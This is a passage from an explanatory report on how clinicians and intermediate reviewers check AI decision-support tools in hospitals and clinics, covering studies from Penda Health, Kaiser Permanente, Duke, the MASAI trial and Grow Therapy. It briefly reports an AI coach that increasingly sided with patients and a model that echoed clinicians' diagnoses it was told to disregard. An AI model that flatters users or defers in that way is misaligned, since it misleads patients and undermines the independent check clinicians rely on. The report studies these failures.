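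The AI-first group took an average of 631 seconds per case and the AI-second group 688, a difference that again could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. Forming an opinion and then revising it may well take longer than starting from the AI's advice, but the analysis that left out the six physicians was unplanned.

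Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' diagnoses influenced the model's. In AI-second cases, the model was given the physician's diagnoses before it produced its own list, with instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the clinician's diagnosis from the model until the model has produced its own.

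Even so, the second opinion improved the final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. An earlier study with the same cases and scoring had found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. The newer study's researchers credit their collaborative design for the difference, but their physicians also had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier study.

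### Reading order in radiology

Radiology software can show its marks after the radiologist's own reading (second-reader mode) or from the start (concurrent mode). Concurrent mode is close to showing the AI's advice first, because a radiologist who has seen a mark can no longer read the image without knowing about it.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, pooled reading times for both modes. Second-reader mode added an average of 77.5 seconds per scan, while concurrent mode saved 11.4 seconds. For a radiologist who reads 30 scans a day, that would add about 39 minutes or save about six. But neither change was statistically significant, and the comparison between modes draws on different studies, with different software and readers. According to the analysis, reading independently first also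 helps radiologists keep their own skills, a benefit that reading times wouldn't capture.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly compared the two reading orders while measuring both time and accuracy. Two studies from 2025 measured both for detecting brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall, but they compared reading with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI, and sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%. Inexperienced readers found every aneurysm with AI, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, both radiologists were slower with AI. The junior radiologist's time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior's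 from 89 to 103. Because AI can speed up or slow down the same task, comparing results from separate studies can't show much about the effect of reading order.

### AI Consult on request

The fullest account of a change in when advice reaches clinicians comes from Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most of the patients. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its record system. Clinicians who pressed it chose a kind of feedback, such as a short summary or a treatment plan, and a language model commented on the notes they had typed so far.

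Clinicians' use of the tool grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, according to Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported about 60%, possibly because they counted later months. In September 2024, clinicians used the tool in 81% of visits at one clinic but 41% at another.

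Interviews with staff suggest why the tool went unused in many visits. Some clinicians used it only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. One compared using it for familiar cases to typing one plus one into a calculator. Nine thought it could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them from going to ask a colleague. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that giving advice only on request is vulnerable to clinicians' overconfidence and recommended that developers look for alternatives.

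Clinicians often did not act on advice they had asked for. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested the longest form of feedback. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, the notes contained a potentially harmful plan and the model gave helpful guidance, but the clinician went ahead with the plan.

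The reviewers also judged that 115 responses contained harmful recommendations, 67 of which appeared at least partly in the final notes. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The researchers rechecked the responses with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such advice appears in the final notes if the clinician changes nothing, whereas a correction requires the clinician to act. This could explain the difference without clinicians having preferred bad advice. The model may also have been deferring to the clinician's notes, as GPT-4 did in the American experiment.

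Penda's own team had found no harmful responses in an earlier audit of 100 cases. The later reviewers found about eight per 100 cases, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

### The automatic traffic light

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a background check that reads the notes whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or medications. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can view or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

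NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how an AI tool's alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and through the stethoscope she heard a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist later confirmed it. Njeri says the tool's recommendations help about half the time and are rarely wrong.

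Penda took several attempts to find the right moment for the advice. It first ran the check only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Another version checked too early. When the clinician acknowledged a red alert, the tool checked whatever section the clinician was still writing and produced another inappropriate alert.

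Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so even an immediate alert came too late. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit. The system also responded more slowly when many clinicians used it at once, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Without the green tick, clinicians had waited in case an alert was coming.

### The 2025 comparison

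From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report comparing the two groups across 39,849 visits, but the groups in their table add up to 39,579. The paper lists 20,589 visits for the AI group and OpenAI lists 20,859, so two swapped digits probably explain the gap.

During the first month, the induction period, clinicians had some training and engineers fixed problems. In March, Penda began a campaign to increase use of the tool. Respected colleagues coached the others, and managers told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made errors than those without it.

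| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. The software recorded red alerts for both groups but showed them only to clinicians with the tool. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Once the campaign was under way, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

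A background check should interrupt clinicians only when something is wrong, but AI Consult still interrupted them often. At the start, 45% of visits in the AI group triggered at least one red alert on the first check. By the end, the share had fallen to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have learned which details to include in the notes to avoid an alert.

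Median visit time was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians using the tool avoided about one treatment error per 14 visits, or one for roughly every 48 extra minutes. They also avoided errors in diagnosis and history-taking in that time, so the extra time per error of any kind was lower, but staff in a busy clinic would still notice it.

The reviewers judged care from clinicians' notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, could therefore come from better recording of the same care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

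Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

### The 2026 trial

The follow-up trial measured patients' outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, so all of an officer's patients belonged to the same group (a cluster-randomized design). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analyzed 9,347.

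The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, though this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction changed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, so the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw an officer without the tool, while at another 1,088 of 1,489 saw an officer with it. The adjusted estimate is better, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment should be treated with caution.

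A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both. Like the 2025 comparison, the panel relied on written notes. The trial found no difference in more specific measures, including the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

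Decisions may have improved without a measurable effect on patients, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. If 98% of them avoid treatment failure without the tool, even a good tool has few failures to prevent. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Their results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

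Officers also followed much of the advice only in part. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, the panel rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Penda had added no incentives for the trial, so the results show how clinicians respond when they are free to ignore the tool.

The increase in time was much smaller in the trial than in the 2025 comparison. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, though visits were slightly longer overall in the AI group. The two studies may have measured different parts of the visit, or clinicians may have become quicker at handling alerts.

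### How much was due to timing

One argument for automatic advice is that it covers more visits. At Penda, about half of visits still went unchecked with the button after eight months, whereas the background check covered every visit by design. Penda's failed attempt to run the check at the laboratory or pharmacy door suggests that advice works better if it arrives before the clinician tells the patient the plan, but Penda published no figures from that test.

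Neither of the large comparisons tested timing, because both compared clinicians who had the background check with clinicians who had no AI advice. Comparing the button with the background check doesn't isolate the effect of timing either, because Penda changed several things at once. The background check had colour-coded alerts, detailed instructions for the model and a summary of clinical guidelines. The model may also have changed. Obong'o and colleagues identify the button's model as GPT-4, but according to the safety review it was GPT-4o, the same model the background check used.

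The induction month is the best clue to how much automatic advice achieves by itself. Clinicians got the advice automatically that month, yet they left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. The improvement came after Penda had made the software more reliable and started coaching. In the 2026 trial, officers with the tool wrote better notes without new incentives. But that trial began four days after the earlier comparison ended, so some of them had probably already been coached.

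To isolate the effect of timing, Penda could give all its clinicians the same model, instructions and coaching, and randomize only when the advice appears. Half could see it as they leave each field, and the other half after they complete the whole plan but before they explain it to the patient.

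## Who reviews, and which cases they see

The clinician treating the patient had to deal with the AI's comments wherever Penda placed them in the visit. A hospital can reduce that clinician's workload by having an intermediate reviewer screen the tool's outputs first, which moves checking away from the bedside. It can also adopt selective review, in which only some cases are checked, but this misses anything the skipped checks would have caught.

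### A nurse between the model and the ward

The invented hospital had 10,000 admissions, 500 of them with sepsis. At the low threshold, it got 1,825 alerts, of which 400 were correct. Suppose a nurse in another building reviews the chart behind every alert, again for three minutes each, and passes on 95% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones. The ward then sees 665 alerts, of which 57% are correct, compared with 46% with the better model and no nurse.

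The nurse's review saves ward staff 58 hours but takes her 91. The hospital's total review time rises from 91 hours to about 125 because two people now check every alert she passes on. The arrangement saves money only if an hour of her time costs less than about 64% of an hour of ward staff time. She also stops 20 correct alerts from reaching ward staff.

The reviewer may still help on balance by reducing fatigue. If tired clinicians respond properly to 60% of correct alerts, as assumed earlier, the ward reaches 240 septic patients without her. With her, clinicians would receive 380 correct alerts and far fewer false ones, and the ward would reach more than 240 patients if they responded properly to just over 63% of the correct alerts. Under the higher threshold, they would need to respond properly to 80%.

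The hospital could also handle alerts differently depending on their scores. In the next table, "borderline" alerts are the 1,050 with scores between the low and high thresholds. Hours are rounded.

| | Alerts the ward sees | Share correct | Septic patients flagged to the ward | Nurse's hours | Ward's hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward reviews everything | 1,825 | 22% | 400 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
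| Nurse screens everything first | 665 | 57% | 380 | 91 | 33 | 125 |
| Nurse screens only borderline alerts | 1,060 | 37% | 395 | 53 | 53 | 106 |
| Nobody reviews borderline alerts | 775 | 39% | 300 | 0 | 39 | 39 |

Only the last arrangement takes less time than leaving everything to the ward, and it does so by missing 100 septic patients. Of the three alternatives, screening only the borderline alerts misses the fewest septic patients, but that result rests on the assumption that the nurse sorts borderline alerts as well as the rest, and they are probably the hardest to judge. In the second row, if she passed on fewer than three-quarters of the correct alerts, the ward would hear about fewer septic patients than under the high threshold, which needs no nurse.

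### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, runs a remote review of this kind across its hospitals in northern California. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying there or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes a program in which a specially trained nurse reviews the chart remotely and then contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, whose job is to go to patients who are getting worse. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician, who can start a rescue protocol or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse keeps monitoring the chart to make sure that hospital staff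 follow the program's standards.

Ward staff do not see the score. In a two-hospital pilot that began in 2013, clinicians could look at it on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. When Kaiser extended the program to 19 more hospitals, it hid the score to limit alert fatigue.

Those 19 hospitals started the program at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Patients crossed the alert threshold in 15,487 hospitalizations with the program running and in 28,462 before it started. Within 30 days of crossing it, 15.8% of patients had died with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for severity of illness, other conditions and the trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 520 deaths a year. Fewer patients also went to intensive care. Mortality hardly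 changed among ward patients who never crossed the threshold, so the extra attention to patients with alerts doesn't seem to have harmed the others.

This is a large effect, and the unadjusted death rate fell at all 19 hospitals after the program started, though some had only about a hundred alerted patients by the end of the study. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients or most of the hospitals. They also found no clinically important changes in vital signs, treatments or care directives that could explain the lower mortality, and they accept that a wider change in the hospitals' culture might have been responsible.

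Even if the program saved those lives, the remote nurses may not have been the cause, because Kaiser also staffed every hospital day and night with rapid-response nurses who had no patients of their own, and it standardized rescue and palliative care. Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier randomized trial in which clinicians received deterioration alerts directly. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not fall. The difference in results could come from Kaiser's extra staff, the weaker design of its study, or the small size of the earlier trial.

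The remote nurses may not have filtered many alerts. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the remote nurse contacts the hospital after a preliminary chart review, and the two nurses then go through the case together. If that happens for every alert, the remote nurse prepares cases more than she screens them. She would screen out few correct alerts, and the treating clinicians would still deal with a colleague who knows the case rather than a pop-up.

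A reviewer away from the bedside also adds redundancy. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* points out that wards often fail to rescue patients because raising the alarm depends on individual bedside staff. High-reliability industries use redundancy so that one failure doesn't bring down the system, and notifying remote staff adds a second way to learn that a patient is in trouble. Kaiser gave up some of that benefit when it hid the score from bedside staff. If the remote nurse overlooks an alert, the bedside nurse has only her own observations to go on, and the model identifies just 49% of the patients who deteriorate.

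Few hospitals could copy the program on their own. It handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or roughly two a day at each. A single hospital would have to pay for 8,760 hours of nurse cover a year to review about 760 alerts. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that the program is economical because the hospitals share the nurses. AHRQ still presented the program as an innovation in *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), but no later mortality results appear to be public.

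### What the nurses at Duke did with the score

Duke University Hospital gave the review to nurses after an earlier pop-up alert failed. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Clinicians cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve.

Its replacement, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department in November 2018. A rapid-response nurse carries a tablet that lists every adult patient in the department. Patients whose risk score exceeds 60% appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse phones the emergency physician about each patient in red or black. If the physician decides that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse uses the tablet to track whether staff complete each recommended step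 over the next six hours.

This nurse is an intermediate reviewer who may not diagnose sepsis or rule it out. She can take a patient off her list only after speaking to the physician, so even a false alert leads to a phone call. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues) reports about seven patients marked red and 14 marked black on an average day, which makes about 21 calls. Only one flag in five was correct at the threshold for red, so five or six of those calls would concern red patients who were not going to develop sepsis.

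Replacing the pop-up with a phone call from a colleague probably still benefits the physician. She can cancel a pop-up in a second without thinking about the patient, but a colleague on the phone expects an answer.

The designers had planned for the nurse to read the tablet and call the physician. In practice, the nurses opened the patient's full record before calling, so they could present the whole clinical picture and answer the physician's questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence". The nurses also kept a paper form next to the app because early versions lacked room for their notes. After a workflow change, they also phoned bedside nurses to check that patients had received the antibiotics a physician had ordered. They did all this between other duties across the hospital.

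Much of the effort was social. Rapid-response nurses had barely dealt with emergency physicians before, and some physicians resented calls from a nurse about a computer's prediction. *Repairing Innovation*, a social-science study of the project by Elish and Watkins, uses the term "repair work" for how the nurses smoothed over the professional hierarchy and chose how to present a risk score to a doctor. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules and gauged physicians' mood by asking how they were doing. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, citing the news site STAT, adds that the nurses sometimes waited to discuss several patients in one call to avoid seeming a repeated nuisance, and that the effort took a toll on their well-being.

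The three minutes per alert in the invented hospital include none of this. A manager who budgets for a remote nurse by timing how long she has each chart open will budget too little, and the uncounted work may wear the nurse out. Duke limited the load and considered four high-risk alerts an hour the ideal maximum for one nurse. Setting up the system took much more work. Sendak and colleagues estimate that it required about 8,000 staff hours, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting students and trainees.

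The benefit to patients is less clear than at Kaiser. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) claims that since 2018 Sepsis Watch has raised compliance with the federal sepsis treatment standard by 89%, and that the ratio of actual deaths to the number expected for patients that ill has fallen by 27%. The institute built the tool, and its annual report is not peer-reviewed. The 89% must be a relative increase, since 51% of septic patients received the first three hours of recommended care on time before the launch. Higher compliance doesn't show that more patients survived. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes a systematic review that found no evidence of lower mortality where hospitals followed the standard.

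Sendak and colleagues planned to compare patients before and after the launch of Sepsis Watch. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, describes a phased roll-out. The results don't seem to have appeared in a journal. Without a simultaneous comparison group, a before-and-after study would have trouble separating the tool's effects from those of other changes in American hospitals after 2018.

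Duke has kept expanding the tool. A second version went live at Duke Regional Hospital in June 2024 and sent 614 pages about 436 patient encounters in its first 60 days, or about ten pages a day. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on emergency department patients from another health system, Summa Health. A hospital that adopts the model would still have to find nurses to make the calls.

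### One reader or two

An intermediate reviewer leaves the total amount of checking the same or increases it. The best evidence on reducing the amount of checking comes from breast screening. In traditional screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. According to Lund University, AI software in the MASAI trial gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read those with low scores while two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

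*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44% in the trial's interim results. If every reading counts equally, 1,000 mammograms took about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so only about one in eight had a second reader. In another early analysis, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group.

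Screening also finds slow-growing tumors that would never have harmed the woman, so a higher detection rate isn't necessarily an improvement. Interval cancers are a stricter test, because if single reading were missing cancers, they should be among them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines interval cancers as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

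In a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, AI-supported mammography screening was non-inferior to standard double reading on interval cancers, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 with double reading, or about 82 interval cancers against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a 12% reduction. The arithmetic is right, but a gap of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

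Women in the AI group were also less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancers in the following two years, ecancer reports. According to the medical reference service epocrates, sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading, significantly lower than with AI (P = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% for both, so the lighter workload did not come with more false alarms.

MASAI is stronger evidence than most studies of review because its main outcome doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. A missed cancer eventually becomes apparent, whether or not anyone audits the mammogram. But the trial tested the scores and the marks together. The marks may have helped single readers find cancers they would otherwise have missed, so a hospital that adopted only the scores could get a worse result. Every woman also had at least one radiologist look at her images, so the trial supports removing the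 second reader from low-risk mammograms but doesn't show what would happen if a hospital removed the first.

### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without information about the patient, such as the clinical history. The patient information improved the radiologists' assessments, but the predictions did not consistently do so.

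This happened because radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own and treated it as independent evidence, which it often isn't. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow at the base of a lung and suspects pneumonia, and the AI then reports that pneumonia is likely. She feels surer, but the AI may have responded to the same shadow, in which case its agreement adds little evidence.

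Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a hospital should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. In MASAI, by contrast, human readers had the AI's score and marks. The calculation suggests that a review step can take time without improving the decision, even when the reviewer and the tool each perform well alone.

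The calculation rests on how radiologists behaved in an experiment, and no hospital tested the resulting rule on its patients. Radiologists might also learn to use predictions better with training or feedback, which would weaken the case for separating them from the AI. Still, if a department with 100 chest X-rays a day let the AI report the 60 it is most certain about, its radiologists' work would fall by 60%. But if the AI were wrong about 1% of those X-rays, about 220 patients a year would get a wrong report that no person had looked at.

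### Reviewing only the exceptions

Some services produce too much AI output for people to read all of it. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach that patients can talk to between sessions. The coach replies to patients directly, so any human review comes afterwards. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised about 350,000 of these conversations over ten months.

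During a conversation, a second language model checks each patient message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If it detects a serious risk, the software pauses the coach, shows a crisis line number and notifies the therapist. Afterwards, another model scores the whole conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians then read some of the conversations, starting with the safety events. They read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations than of the others, and add a random sample of those the software did not flag.

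Scult and colleagues think this is both safer and cheaper than asking clinicians to approve every message. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour, and note that errors become rarer as the AI improves. Hospital executives have reached similar conclusions about their own tools. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says that physicians won't check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says that relying on a person in the loop as the main protection isn't sustainable and that "there are not enough humans".

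At Grow Therapy, reviewers judged flagged conversations to be lower in quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. They also found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its threshold. In conversations about personal conflicts, they found that the AI coach increasingly sided with the patient, apparently because it kept so much of the earlier conversation in memory. Engineers shortened the memory, and the coach's scores on this point improved.

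Three of the five researchers work for the company, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it. They had no comparison group, so they can't show that clinicians who read every conversation would have done worse. They also don't report how many hours the reviews took, so it's hard to judge how much time the system saved. Their account is stronger evidence that such a system can run at this scale and find correctable faults than that it finds most of those faults.

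### Errors in the cases nobody checks

A fourfold difference between flagged and unflagged conversations can coexist with a great many unnoticed failures. Suppose the software flags a share *f* of all conversations and flagged ones are four times as likely to be poor. Then

share of poor conversations that the software flags = 4*f* / (1 + 3*f*)

If it flags 5% of conversations, it catches only 17% of the poor ones, even if clinicians read everything it flags. Flagging 10% catches 31%, and it has to flag 20% to catch half. Nobody is likely to read the poor conversations it doesn't flag.

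The most serious objection to selective review in general is that software that might be wrong decides which cases people check. If a mammography model gives low scores to a certain kind of tumor, the women who have it lose their second reader. Only a check that ignores the score can reveal this pattern, however many high-scoring cases are reviewed, so the random sample of unflagged conversations is important despite its small size.

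However, random checks take time, and most turn up nothing. At the invented hospital, 8,175 patients had no alert, and 100 of those had sepsis. If a nurse audits a random 5% of the 8,175 at three minutes each, she spends about 20 hours on 409 charts and finds about five patients with sepsis, far too late to help them. That is about four hours for each case found, compared with less than 14 minutes for each correct alert.

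The audit is meant to estimate how many patients the model misses, and five cases are too few for a precise estimate. They would be compatible with anything from about 40 to 230 missed patients in the whole hospital. An audit that finds no errors can mislead even more. As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If a radiologist checks 300 X-rays and finds no AI errors, the AI could still be wrong on as many as one in 100. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, the radiologist would have to check 3,000 X-rays without finding an error.

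But the number of cases an audit needs depends on how rare the errors are, and hardly at all on how many cases the service handles. The imaginary radiology department leaves about 21,900 X-rays a year to the AI, so reading 3,000 of them would take 14% of the time saved. A small clinic that leaves 3,000 a year to the AI would have to read them all and would save no time. Selective review, like Kaiser's remote nurses, suits large organizations best, unless small ones pool their audits.

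Some services can wait for outcomes instead. Sweden could count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because women with a missed tumor eventually need a diagnosis. That takes two years, and a model that changes every few months may have been replaced by then. A conversation with an AI coach, or a discharge summary that leaves out a drug, may not lead to any later event that anyone would trace back to the tool.

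### When follow-up is the bottleneck

After an alert passes review, someone still has to act on it. At the panel that Becker's Hospital Review covered, executives from three health systems were more concerned about follow-up care than about reviewing AI findings. Adusumalli, a cardiologist, gave the example of software that detects possible heart disease on a CT scan or an electrocardiogram. The patient then needs an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart) followed by an appointment, and may wait a long time for both. Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia built a tool that searches the past year's MRI scans for signs of neurological disease. It found many patients worth calling back, but the team was too small to see them all.

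If such a tool flags 50 patients a week for an echocardiogram and the hospital has 30 free slots a week, the waiting list grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 patients are waiting, and someone who joins the list waits nearly seven weeks. A more sensitive model would find more disease but make everyone wait longer, including the patients who most need the scan.

An intermediate reviewer could keep the list from growing by removing the 20 least urgent patients each week. She would then be rationing scans as well as checking the software, and her mistakes would matter more, because a patient she removes gets no scan. If the flags contain too little information to rank patients by urgency, the hospital would do better to raise the threshold or pay for more slots. Pfeffer says Stanford tries to work this out beforehand, for example by calculating how many more cardiologists it would need if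 software analyzed its echocardiograms.

When the problem is follow-up, a hospital can benefit more from extra staff to treat patients than from extra staff to review alerts. Duke's physicians believed that most failures in treating sepsis came from steps that staff never completed, so they designed much of Sepsis Watch to track treatment after the diagnosis. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses had no other patients to look after, so they could go to a patient at any hour. A hospital that hired only the remote nurse would send better alerts to a ward where nobody was free to act on them.

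## Whether review by the treating clinician catches errors

Where a hospital has no remote nurse or second reader, only the treating clinician has the chance to catch the tool's mistakes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write in *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026) that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, though the legal texts require less.

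The argument for requiring the treating clinician to approve every output has four premises: she can tell when an output is wrong, she has time to check it, she is free to disagree with it, and the harm her checks prevent outweighs the work they add. If she notices an error but isn't free to override the output, she will act on it just as if she had missed the error.

### The case for approving every output

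The treating clinician often knows things that the software doesn't. For example, she may know that a patient has always had a fast heart rate, or that he would refuse an operation whatever the scan showed. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025) argues that AI cannot fully understand patients' values, preferences and circumstances, and that clinicians can't leave discussions of consent or uncertain outcomes to an algorithm. Rattan advises Medical Protection, which defends doctors and dentists against patients' complaints and claims.

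Review can also remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably the best figure in favour of review, but notes are a favourable case. A clinician who checks a note of her own consultation can remember the conversation, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly.

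Defenders of review also want someone to be answerable. In focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." A patient in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a synthesis of interview studies, called the AI "just a tool" and said that checking it was the doctor's responsibility. Many clinicians agree. In *Writing patient messages with AI*, from Today's Hospitalist, Timothy Burdick, a physician who studies AI-drafted messages at Dartmouth, says he expects physician oversight to remain necessary however good the drafts become.

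Requiring review of every output also avoids the main weakness of selective review, which is that software selects the cases people skip. The rule is easy to enforce because the record system can block unsigned outputs.

### Doctors who kept trusting a false label

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of doctors' attitudes to AI, found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of respondents said that they would follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague if they disagreed with an AI tool. Doctors would still have to notice a tool's error to respond in this way.

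Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians notice when patients' results contradict an AI. They recruited 241 physicians online for two experiments and analyzed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks. Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development and saw 60 invented patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

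In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the group labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the other. The false label would have harmed real patients. About ten fewer patients received the drug in the group of 30 labelled less sensitive than in the other group, so about five fewer recovered.

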